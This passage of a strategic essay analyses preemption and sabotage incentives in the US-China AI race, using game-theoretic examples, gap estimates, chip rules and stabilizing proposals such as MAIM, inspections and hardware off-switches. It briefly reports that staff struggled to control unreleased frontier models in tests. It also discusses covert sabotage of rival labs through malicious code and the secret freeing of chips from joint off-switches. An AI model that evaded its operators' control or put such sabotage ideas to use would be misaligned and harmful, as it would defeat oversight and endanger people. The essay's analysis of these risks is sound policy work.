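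Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* explains why preemptive wars are rare by comparing the first-strike advantage with the losses from fighting. Suppose two equal states dispute something worth 100, and war would inflict losses worth 20 on each. If the side that strikes first has a 60% chance of winning, either side can expect 60 − 20 = 40 from attacking first. Both would then accept any division that gives each at least 40, such as an equal split. If striking first brings a 75% chance of winning, either side can expect 55 from doing so, and no division of 100 can give both that much.

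Even the smaller advantage raises the minimum each state would accept from 30 to 40. The states can then agree only on divisions between 40–60 and 60–40, instead of any from 30–70 to 70–30, so talks can more easily fail for other reasons.

Reiter adds that striking first does political damage, such as the loss of allies, and he considers this an important reason for restraint. Meir's decision fits this explanation well.

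Preemptive wars could be a small share of all wars even if preemption is likely in some crises. If only six crises since 1816 had offered a very large first-strike advantage, and three had ended in preemptive war, the risk in such a crisis would be 50%. There is no agreed list of those crises. Reiter's count also leaves out sabotage that falls short of war, the most likely form of attack on an AI project. If each side lost only 5 from sabotage, instead of 20, even the 60% chance of winning in the example would rule out a bargain.

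### What mobilization would mean for AI

A government could mobilize for an AI race by ordering companies to pool their computing power in a single project, or by taking over their laboratories and moving the staff and models to guarded sites. The US and Chinese governments have done neither. The comparison between these steps and the mobilizations of 1914, 1967 and 1973 is an inference, since historians of those crises were not writing about AI.

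Van Evera points out that states can attack or mobilize to forestall either an attack or a mobilization. An AI crisis could produce all four combinations. For example, a government might sabotage a rival's laboratories before the rival could secure them, or secure its own because it expected sabotage. It might also pool its chips because it thought its rival was about to.

This last motive has a precedent in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *Historical Trends on Preemption* calls the project "a preemptive race" against a supposed German effort. The German programme had lost most of its momentum by 1942. Allied investigators found strong evidence in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the American project continued. A government that pooled its laboratories because of a mistaken report might also find it hard to stop.

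Four conditions help explain why leaders attacked in two of the crises and waited in the third:

| | Germany, 1914 (attacked) | Israel, 1967 (attacked) | Israel, 1973 (waited) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gain from striking first** | Large, in its leaders' view | Very large | Small |
| **Cost of staying ready** | Time lost while Russia mobilized | Heavy strain on the economy | Low until the last day |
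| **Main ally** | Austria-Hungary, already at war | United States, hesitant | United States, opposed to a strike |
| **Warning** | About a day | About three weeks | About ten hours |

Pooling would bring a head start, though perhaps not a decisive one. Suppose five companies each own a fifth of a country's AI chips and use 40% of them for research. Each company's research then uses 8% of the country's chips. If the government secretly combined only the research chips, one project would have 40%, five times as much as any company had, and no customer would lose service. If the pace of research grows with the square root of computing power, the project would move about 2.2 times as fast, so a month of secret work would gain roughly five extra weeks. A government that thought five weeks could decide the race would react much as Joffre did to a day's delay in mobilizing.

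The head start might also take a while to appear. Companies use different software, and researchers, unlike reservists in 1914, can resign. A rushed merger could slow the work at first, just as a partial mobilization would have disrupted Russia's railways.

A rival would gain less by striking pooled data centres than Israel gained by destroying Egypt's bombers in 1967, because the data centres would not be the victim's main means of retaliation. Companies can also keep copies of their models elsewhere, which Egypt could not do with its bombers. But if a government gathered its best models and researchers at a few sites, those sites would become more tempting targets, at least until the government had protected them.

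Staying ready would probably put different pressures on the two sides. Israel's reservists produced nothing while they waited in the desert, so Israel had a reason to fight or stand down. A pooled AI project would lose revenue from customers but make progress every week, so its owner would be under pressure to continue rather than attack. The rival would be under pressure to attack, because it would be losing ground while keeping its hackers or missiles on alert.

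In an AI crisis, allies could restrain a state considering an attack, as the United States restrained Israel in 1973, or embolden it, as Germany emboldened Austria-Hungary by promising support in July 1914.

The United States depends on Taiwan for advanced chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them, so it would have a strong reason to listen to partners who opposed a strike. Their objections might carry less weight if they feared Chinese AI as much as Washington did. China relies less on any single ally, but it would still have to consider its trading partners. A government that expected to win the AI race within months might not care much about losing foreign support later.

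Warning time would depend on how openly a government acted. If it cut off commercial customers, they would notice within minutes, and the news would spread faster than Russia's red mobilization posters did in 1914. Pooling research chips would be much easier to hide. Even so, a rival that discovered the pooling would not usually have to respond the next day, because the combined project would probably need months to succeed.

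Hidden access to the laboratories could shorten that time sharply. If a government planned to stop its rival with malicious code already inside the rival's networks, a takeover might lead to new security checks that closed off this access. The government would then have to act before the checks began, as the Germans had to reach Liège before the Belgians strengthened its defences. The government's leaders might have only hours to decide, like Meir, but they would probably have much weaker evidence of their rival's intentions.

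## Short leads and the spread of capabilities

A lead of weeks or months, such as a government might gain by pooling its laboratories, is worth fighting over only if the leader can use it before the rival catches up. If rivals match each advance within months, being first brings too little to justify the risk of racing ahead or attacking.

In an earlier example, a sprint cost 30, and a strike cost 40 and had a 90% chance of stopping an exposed project. Suppose that each month of sole possession is worth 4 to the leader and costs the rival 4, and that the two are equals again once the rival catches up. (These figures are invented.)

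| Length of the lead | Gain from an unopposed sprint | Gain from striking a known sprint |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 66 | 46 |
| 12 months | 18 | 3 |
| 6 months | −6 | −18 |

Wildeford and Delaney think the years from 2022 to 2025 looked much like the bottom row. The United States stayed ahead, but no sudden jump gave it a large lead, and China was only about six months behind. A defender of MAIM, commenting under their article, agreed that rivals have less reason to sabotage each other if they are confident the gap will stay small until the end.

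### How far behind is China?

The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of ability and measures how long Chinese models take to match the scores of American ones. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 and the leading Chinese models scored about 145, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed in April.

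That comparison is of little use for understanding 2026. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this lag is a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China.

Other estimates compare test scores instead of dates. Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7%, Caixin Global reported in April (*US and China reach near parity in AI model performance*, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). The state-run newspaper China Daily put it at around 3% in October (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

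These percentages are hard to convert into time. Three points on a test might represent a few weeks of progress when scores are rising quickly, or a year when the best models are close to full marks.

Estimates in months have problems too, because companies release models at irregular intervals. Suppose American models score 150 in May and 160 in September, and a Chinese model scores 154 in October. The gap is five months measured from the May model and one month measured from the September model. Drawing a straight line between the two American scores gives a gap of about three and a half months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 therefore prefers to fit smooth trends to both countries' models.

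Estimates of the gap for late 2026 still differ widely. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* puts it at two to three months. Ahmed (2026) warned on 27 November in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months. Epoch AI's method is the most transparent, and its results suggest a gap of roughly four to seven months in released models before the latest American restrictions took effect.

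### How advances spread

Capabilities spread most easily through published research. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and revealed little about how it worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with a paper explaining its training. Other developers could then use the method without repeating all of DeepSeek's experiments.

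Open-weight models spread AI capabilities even to states that do little research of their own. A government that downloads one still needs chips to run it and people who can adapt it, but it does not have to train it.

Developers can also train a model on answers from a better one, a technique called *distillation*. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to improve an Alibaba model. Distillation cannot reproduce all of the better model's abilities, and the researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

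Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

Theft could close the gap fastest. A trained model is a set of files, and Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal one if it wanted to. The thief would get the model's full abilities at once, but would still need the computing power to use it widely and the skill to build the next one.

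Blocking these routes would weaken a rival's reason to prefer spying to sabotage.

### The chip rule and other forces that widen the gap

The United States moved to block one of these routes in November 2026. Export controls already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries' data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around the controls this way.

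The rule took effect on 19 November. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. They also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers.

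American AI companies have meanwhile become better at blocking distillation. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on anonymous sources, these safeguards helped delay the next flagship model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Z.AI had planned to release the model in November, but the chip rule could now push it into 2027. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad.

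Slower releases would widen the gap even if Chinese researchers learned just as quickly. A company's best model is three months old on average if it releases a model every six months, and six months old if it releases one every 12 months.

Chinese companies may find ways around some of this. Z.AI released a smaller model on 23 November and said a new design let it match models about three to four times its size. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* is more pessimistic, because the US government and American companies are acting against several of the Chinese companies' methods at once.

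A lead can also widen through feedback, because better models bring in customers, whose money buys more chips, which are used to train better models. RAND has modelled this kind of feedback with two economies, tracking the gaps between them in technology, AI use and hardware, to find out when a temporary lead becomes lasting. Suppose, for illustration, that feedback adds 20% to a six-month lead each year and copying removes 50%. The lead shrinks to about four months after a year. If feedback instead adds 50% and copying removes 20%, the lead grows to nearly eight months.

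Segal expects the gap between the AI powers and their followers to widen if AI can rapidly improve itself. He is thinking mainly of middle powers, but the same could happen to China if it had too few chips to run many AI researchers.

### Models that rivals cannot test

All of these estimates compare models that outsiders can use. The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reports that both American companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The article, which draws on more than two dozen sources, also reports that staff have struggled to control these models in tests and that some people at the companies want to keep future models for internal use only.

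Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that appeared stronger than its best available model and that it did not plan to release. Fortune (2026) reported that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time.

China has hidden models too. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, the security researcher Carlos Perez says that the real gap may therefore be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. If both countries' laboratories progress steadily, the real gap is roughly:

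public gap + months the American models stay hidden − months the Chinese models stay hidden

If American companies hold their models back for five months and Chinese companies for one, a public gap of six months means a real gap of ten. If Chinese analysts can narrow the American delay only to between two and eight months, their estimate of the real gap ranges from 7 to 13 months. According to the first table, a sprint would bring a net loss at the bottom of that range and a large gain at the top.

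Secrecy also affects the gap, because outsiders need to query a model to distil it. If companies stopped releasing their best models, Chinese developers would lose a source of training data, and stealing the models would become more attractive.

To Beijing, a company that withholds a model because it is unsafe looks much like one secretly preparing to race ahead. The pretraining records that OpenAI and Anthropic now publish may help Beijing a little in telling the two apart. Washington could also be poorly informed. Segal thinks laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do, and a breakthrough could catch governments unprepared.

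### A short lead in a fast takeoff

The case for calm assumes that a six-month lead is small, but that depends on how fast AI capabilities grow. If two projects follow the same path six months apart and capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness arguing for an American lead, therefore treats every month as important.

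Even a 64-fold advantage may not last. If the rapid growth levels off, the follower reaches the leader's level six months later. The leader would have to use the advantage before then, for example to disable the follower's project. In a discussion of the essay *National Security Is Not International Security*, one participant accepts that a decisive lead is plausible if AGI becomes superintelligence extremely fast and armed forces adopt it exceptionally quickly. The recent acceleration in AI research makes such a fast transition to superintelligence more plausible than it was a year ago, but has less bearing on how quickly armed forces would adopt it.

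### Haste in close races

A close race may also tempt developers to neglect safety. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a skill level c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

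Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the laggard must reduce its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It prefers to let the leader win only if:

s ≤ Δ / e

The leader cannot be any more careful than this without losing the race. If e is 0.8, the risk of disaster is 75% with a lead of 0.2 and 25% with a lead of 0.6. It disappears only when the lead reaches 0.8. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that the danger can increase when teams know more about each other's abilities, so openness may not make the race safer.

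Teams in this model choose once and cannot delay the choice to learn more. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states whose knowledge grows over time. In each period, a state can deploy its most powerful technology, deploy a weaker but safer version, or wait. A state that catches up can achieve the same performance more safely than before, so closing the gap sometimes reduces the risk.

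Their result depends on enmity multiplied by how well the laggard's less advanced technology works:

- When the product is high, a gap is riskier than a tie, because the laggard gambles on technology it does not yet understand.
- At middling values a tie is riskier, because a laggard would hold back until it caught up.
- When the product is very low, both states wait until the technology is safe.

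The experiment mentioned earlier, in which falling behind led people to take risks, fits the first case. Roussel and colleagues' model, in which equal states feel the most pressure to race, is closer to Armstrong's result.

If Chinese laboratories are hostile competitors with good technology, setting them back a few more months could make them more reckless. Setting them back so far that they gave up could reduce the risk, but the chip rule seems unlikely to do that soon. The spread of capabilities can also either raise or lower the risk, because it can let a capable laggard catch up and become more careful, or give a harmless laggard a chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues assume that a disaster is worse than losing. A government that saw no difference between the two might gamble in any of these cases.

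### When a small delay changes the winner

A narrow gap also makes modest sabotage more useful. Suppose the gap between two projects' finishing dates varies by chance, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of six months. A state that is three months behind has about a 31% chance of finishing first. Delaying its rival by six months raises that chance to 69%. For a state that is two years behind, the same delay raises the chance from almost nothing to about 0.1%.

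If finishing first is worth 100 more than finishing second, the close follower gains 38 from the sabotage, so a covert operation with expected losses of 10 would be well worth it. If the loser can copy the winner within months and finishing first is worth only 10 more, the follower gains about 4 and the same operation is a mistake. A close race therefore gives a state a reason for sabotage only if its leaders think the finishing order matters, perhaps because they expect a fast takeoff. The victim could also respond with its own sabotage and put the race back roughly where it was.

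### From a model to military power

Stokes argues in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* that a state with AGI must still turn it into power. This applies to armed forces too, which have to connect a new model to weapons and sensors, test it, train people to use it, and change their plans. The study also considers how Washington or Beijing could lose influence as AGI develops.

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) compares AI to general-purpose technologies like electricity or the combustion engine, rather than to a single weapon. It suggests that commercial development could spread military uses quickly and limit the advantage of going first. Noema's *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* similarly argues that countries have often gained more from spreading a technology through their economies than from inventing it. China may be good at spreading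 technology; The Cipher Brief says it is building autonomous drones rapidly and includes drone swarms in its military doctrine.

Suppose the leader gets a powerful model in month 0, its rival gets an equally powerful one in month 6, and both armed forces take equally long to adopt their models.

| | Adoption takes 2 years | Adoption takes 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader's forces can use the model** | Month 24 | Month 2 |
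| **Rival has an equal model** | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| **Rival's forces can use it** | Month 30 | Month 8 |

The leader's forces have the model to themselves for six months in both cases, but with two-year adoption, the rival has an equal model for 18 months before it faces the leader's version in the field. It can use that time to look for weaknesses and prepare defences. It can also cancel the leader's advantage by adopting the model in 18 months instead of 24.

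If adoption takes two months, the leader can use the model for four months before the rival has an equal one, even if the rival adopts its own model instantly. A government that needs five months to detect and stop a project would be too late, but in the two-year case it would have 19 months to spare.

The time a military needs to put a new AI model to use could vary by task. A hacking unit might start using one within weeks, while a fleet of submarine-hunting drones could take years. A six-month lead could therefore be long enough for a cyberattack on a rival's laboratories but far too short to build the forces for a disarming nuclear strike.

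Even a successful attack might not achieve what the leader wanted. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* points out that "wonder-weapons" built with AGI would not remove the limits on turning military strength into political results. For example, a state could defeat another country's army and still be unable to govern that country.

AI research largely avoids these delays, because a laboratory can use a new model to help develop the next one almost immediately. If this faster research extended the lead from six months to 18 while the army was still adopting the original model, the leader's later weapons could also be 18 months ahead of its rival's.

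## Measures that reduce the gain from moving first

A government that fears a rival's first move can make that move less likely to succeed, worsen its consequences for the rival, or make waiting more attractive. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts the ways of averting an attack on an AI project into roughly these three groups. He is writing about strikes, and measures that discourage them can also encourage a sprint.

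### Denial, punishment and reassurance

*Denial* makes an attack unlikely to succeed. A state can shoot down missiles, hide or harden its data centres, and keep spare capacity elsewhere. Denial works without anyone having to believe a threat or a promise, but the state must pay for it in advance, and an attacker can aim at whatever remains unprotected. Mueller also includes a more aggressive kind of denial, destroying the rival's means of attack before the rival can use them, though this would itself be a first strike.

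*Punishment* makes an attacker lose more than it gains. Hitting the attacker's own AI projects in return would be proportionate, but a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice a weak project to destroy a strong one. Mueller therefore thinks the threat has to go beyond AI. But a threat of heavy retaliation for a small or anonymous attack is hard to believe, and if the red line is precise, the rival knows how far it can safely go.

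*Reassurance* makes peace more attractive. Washington could offer Beijing joint research, technology exchanges or evidence of its intentions. Mueller thinks such rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. Threats alone do little to deter a government that is desperate about the alternative to war. Mueller takes rewards seriously because Japan's leaders were desperate in this way when they started a disastrous war in 1941.

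The approaches conflict in places. Mueller writes, "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." Sharing technology may calm a rival, but it also makes the rival better at attacking. Mueller considers better methods of tracing cyberattacks desirable without reservation, because they support punishment without threatening anyone. They would also help a government avoid retaliating for an accident. But if fear of anonymous sabotage keeps a government from sprinting, better tracing would weaken that fear.

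### MAIM's stabilizing measures

In their proposal for MAIM, *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want AI projects to stay open to attack, and look for ways to keep the attacks rare and small.

One measure is an escalation ladder, from spying to bombing, that both sides understand. A government that discovers a sabotaged training run would then be less likely to mistake it for the start of a war. This reduces the fear that leads to preemptive attacks, but it also reduces what a government expects to lose by sabotaging a rival, so the likely result is less war and more sabotage. If a clear ladder halved the expected loss from a strike, the threshold given earlier for striking on suspicion of a secret sprint would drop from 44% to 22%.

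Building data centres far from cities has a similar effect. Hendrycks and colleagues borrow the idea from the superpowers, which put missile silos in remote places so that an attack on them would spare the cities. Having fewer civilians at risk makes a threat to bomb a data centre easier to believe, which discourages sprints, but it also makes carrying out the threat more tempting. Mueller mentions that a state could instead discourage strikes by placing likely targets near civilians, so that hitting them would look more likely to escalate. The state would then be using its own people as a shield.

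Inspections are more promising because they can weaken both the temptation to strike first and the temptation to sprint in secret. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is sprinting in secret, which is above the 44% threshold for striking. Inspectors who would catch 80% of secret sprints, and who never raise a false alarm, then find nothing. The chance of a secret sprint falls to about 17%, so the government should wait. Inspections also make a secret sprint narrowly not worthwhile if the other side strikes whenever inspectors find one.

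Getting access for inspectors is difficult. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look almost identical, so inspectors would need to see code and data that reveal commercial and military secrets. By contrast, inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about the country's tanks and aircraft. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems as inspectors, which could be limited to reporting whether a site was building a forbidden model. Both governments would then have to trust the inspecting AI.

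Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes one possible design, in which AI chips would run only with an operating licence that the other side could withhold. A lagging state could then halt a leader's project without bombing anything. According to the paper, states would probably use this power mainly as leverage, to make a leader slow down or share its technology. But the switches would create a new first-mover advantage, because a state that secretly freed its own chips from the system could shut down its rival's and continue alone.

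### The danger of partial protection

MAIM's supporters want a formal understanding that nobody will fortify large data centres, like the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The earlier example shows why this matters, and why a little protection can be worse than none. The payoffs are as before (100 won or lost in a successful sprint, 30 to attempt one and 40 to strike), and only the chance that a strike works changes:

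| Chance that a strike works | Rival's gain from striking a known sprint | Sprinter's gain, given the rival's best reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | −20 | No sprint, no strike |
| 50% | 10 | 20 | Sprint and strike |
| 30% | −10 | 70 | Sprint, no strike |

When the chance is above 70%, the threat of a strike deters the state from sprinting. Below 40%, the rival has no reason to strike, so the state can sprint without being attacked. Between those levels, sprinting is worthwhile for the state even though the rival will attack, and attacking is worthwhile for the rival. This range resembles the sinkhole that Kent found at middling levels of missile defence.

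A state that protects its data centres gradually would pass through the middle range. It would be safer to stay out of that range, or to reduce the value of the prize before adding much protection.

### Riding out the transition

The AGI Rideout strategy of Frelinger and Mueller aims to help the United States avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, rather than to win or slow the race. One half of the strategy makes the American AI industry more resilient, which both discourages strikes against it and, as in the table, makes an American sprint safer.

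The other half develops ways to counter the military capabilities that rivals get from AI. If American forces could counter the weapons China developed with AI, China would gain less by sprinting and the United States would have less reason to strike first. With the figures above, an unopposed sprint is no longer worthwhile once the prize falls below 30, nor is a strike on an exposed project once the harm from losing falls below about 44.

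If only Washington adopts the strategy, the benefit is lopsided, because China would still have reason to fear American AI and would find it harder to stop. Mueller argues in his chapter that most measures to protect AI projects provide little offensive power, so they should not make a rival feel insecure. A spare data centre or a better firewall does provide little offensive power, but that is less reassuring to a government that fears the AI being developed behind the firewall.

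Differences in how well states cope with AI accidents could also reduce the gain from moving first. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) considers a world in which damaging AI incidents are normal, and argues that even a modest advantage in coping with them could grow into a decisive one. A state that moved second but handled accidents well might end up ahead, which is a reason not to rush.

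Michael Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, has four parts:

- **Restraint.** The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and might cooperate against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
- **Intelligence.** Each would learn as much as possible about the other's AI, and about attacks and accidents.
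- **Investment.** The United States would keep developing and using AI so that it did not fall decisively behind.
- **Resilience.** It would protect its AI systems and the rest of society, and keep enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to escape punishment.

The last part should do the most to discourage strikes. Mazarr accepts that trust is too low for promises to work alone, and sees them as a foundation for other measures. The third part reduces the fear of falling behind, but a rival may be unable to tell it from racing. If both governments insist on a small lead for safety, neither can have what it wants.

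The second and fourth parts also conflict. Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing AI systems while watching the rival's closely. If both countries do this, each will find it harder to see what the other is doing and may become more suspicious.

Mazarr accepts these tensions because he expects progress to be gradual, though he admits that a single, profound threshold could change everything. Progress has been faster since he wrote this in February 2026, which makes his forecast somewhat less likely to hold.

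### Four ways to make a promise costly

Patell and Guest tackle a harder case than Mazarr does. They ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. A bare promise runs into the commitment problem, so they examine four ways to attach a cost to it:

- *Tying hands*: the state pays only if it breaks the promise, for example by losing its reputation.
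- *Sunk costs*: it pays now, whatever it does later.
- *Installment costs*: it pays later, whatever it does.
- *Reducible costs*: it pays now and recovers the money if it keeps the promise.

In one model, the leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival cannot tell which. The rival can start a preventive war, in which each side loses c, or wait and let the leader gain a decisive advantage. If an aggressive leader uses this advantage against the rival, the leader gains V_D and the rival loses V_B. A restrained leader gains nothing by using it.

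Suppose c is 100, V_D is 500 and V_B is 1,000. A restrained leader would accept up to 100 in sunk costs to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would accept up to 600, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance to dominate. An aggressive leader would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from it. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

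The other two methods can work because the leader suffers a loss only if it breaks its promise. If that loss is at least V_D (500 here), even an aggressive leader does better by keeping the promise, so the rival no longer needs to know whether the leader is aggressive.

### Why power and changing intentions undermine promises

The loss needed to hold a country to its promise may be impossibly large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might be too weak to do so. A sum that is enormous today could be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem.

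They call the other main difficulty the type-shift problem. A restrained government can lose an election, or its leaders can change their minds once domination is within reach. If the penalty is too small to restrain an aggressive government, the rival should hold off from war only if the chance of such a change is no higher than:

c / V_B

With the same figures, this is 10%. If the leader has a 3% chance of turning aggressive each year, the cumulative chance is just under 9% over three years but more than 11% over four. A promise that would keep the peace for three years would therefore fail over a four-year presidential term.

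*Foreclosure guarantees* are meant to avoid both problems by removing the United States' option to dominate. It could build AI systems that lacked the dangerous abilities, or that refused to use them even when their operators asked. A rival who was certain of this would have no reason to fear domination by those systems.

Such certainty is a long way off. Developers cannot yet make their models refuse reliably, and someone with a copy of a model can easily undo its training to refuse. The rival would also have to know that there were no secret systems. Even an AI that kept to its limits might contribute to an invention that later became a weapon, or help build a successor without those limits.

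An effective guarantee would reduce both the leader's incentive to sprint and the rival's incentive to attack first, because the leader could no longer gain much by dominating anyone. A promise that only reassures the rival would help less, because the leader could then sprint with less fear of attack.

### Chips in escrow and weapons that cannot attack

Some of the measures Patell and Guest suggest could begin soon. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, but it would have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. That definition could exclude an attack by AI-enabled weapons, which might involve no soldiers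 and be over in an hour.

Signals of this kind can also backfire. If the Pentagon announced special limits on weapons designed by AI, its rivals might conclude that it was close to having such weapons.

The more speculative proposals are more convincing. In one, the United States would house many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. This is better than depositing money, because the chips could stay there indefinitely and remain useful. If the United States were powerful enough, it might take the chips back by force, but it would have to attack its rival and the host at the same time.

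Weapons could also have built-in limits. An *active shield* would fire only after an enemy attack. But either side might try to falsify the evidence it uses to detect an attack, and the rival would need to know that the United States had no ordinary weapons in reserve. A missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace would be simpler, since it would only have to track its own location.

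Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

### Why doubt makes reassurance easier

All this assumes that the rival is sure a decisive advantage is coming. A real government may doubt that AI can provide one, that the United States will get it, or that Washington would use it to destroy other states. Patell and Guest think restraint is much easier to demonstrate to a government with such doubts.

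With the figures above, the rival should stay at peace if the overall chance of domination is no more than 10%. If the United States is certain to get a decisive advantage, the rival can tolerate at most a 10% chance that Washington would abuse it. But if the rival sees a 30% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would then get it, the combined chance is 15%. The rival can then tolerate up to a 67% chance of abuse, so even a weak promise not to abuse the advantage might be enough.

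A rival that expects to catch up needs even less reassurance, because the promise only has to last until it does. Doubt about whether abuse will happen helps less if the feared loss is extreme. At a V_B of 10,000, the rival can tolerate only about a 7% chance of abuse.

Modest claims about what AI can do weaken the temptation both to strike and to sprint, and a state can make them without its rival's cooperation. Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival. The aggressive recommendations in the exercise run by Predd and colleagues suggest that this advice applies at home too. But Mueller notes that the US government has little influence on how AI is perceived compared with companies, which make large claims to attract investment.

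### What each measure needs from the rival

| Measure | Temptation to strike | Temptation to sprint | Needed from the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed escalation ladder | Less fear, but cheaper sabotage | Weaker | Agreement on the steps |
| Remote data centres | Stronger | Weaker | Nothing |
| Inspections | Weaker | Weaker | Access to its projects |
| Resilient AI projects | Weaker | Stronger for their owner | Nothing |
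| Counters to AI-enabled weapons | Weaker for their owner | Weaker for the rival | Nothing |
| Promise not to attack | Slightly weaker | Slightly stronger | Trust, and a matching promise |
| Binding limits on the use of AI | Weaker | Weaker | Ability to check them |

A government could immediately start improving its resilience, its counters to AI-enabled weapons and its tracing of cyberattacks on its own. If it did nothing else, it would be harder to attack and freer to speed up its AI development, so its rival might reasonably feel less safe. It could partly offset this by opening its own projects to inspection or placing chips abroad, but it alone would then bear the risks of openness.

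Leaders and laggards would want different guarantees. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* distinguishes a promise to respect others' sovereignty from a promise to preserve the balance of power, for example by capping computing power or sharing the best models. A leader would prefer the sovereignty promise because the leader could keep most of its advantage. A laggard would prefer the balance-of-power promise because a sovereignty promise that rules out weapons foreseeable today might not cover those that AI invents later.

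*AI 2040*, a scenario by Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, describes an extreme version of the second kind of promise. Countries delay superintelligence until 2040, publish all AI research and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. They also deliberately leave their computing power vulnerable to destruction by one another. Without secret methods or a large lead, a country that sprinted would start with little advantage, but the plan needs far more cooperation than any of the others.

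A laggard has a reason to press for such terms early, while it still has the military and economic strength to bargain. The leader has less reason to agree if it expects its position to improve every month.
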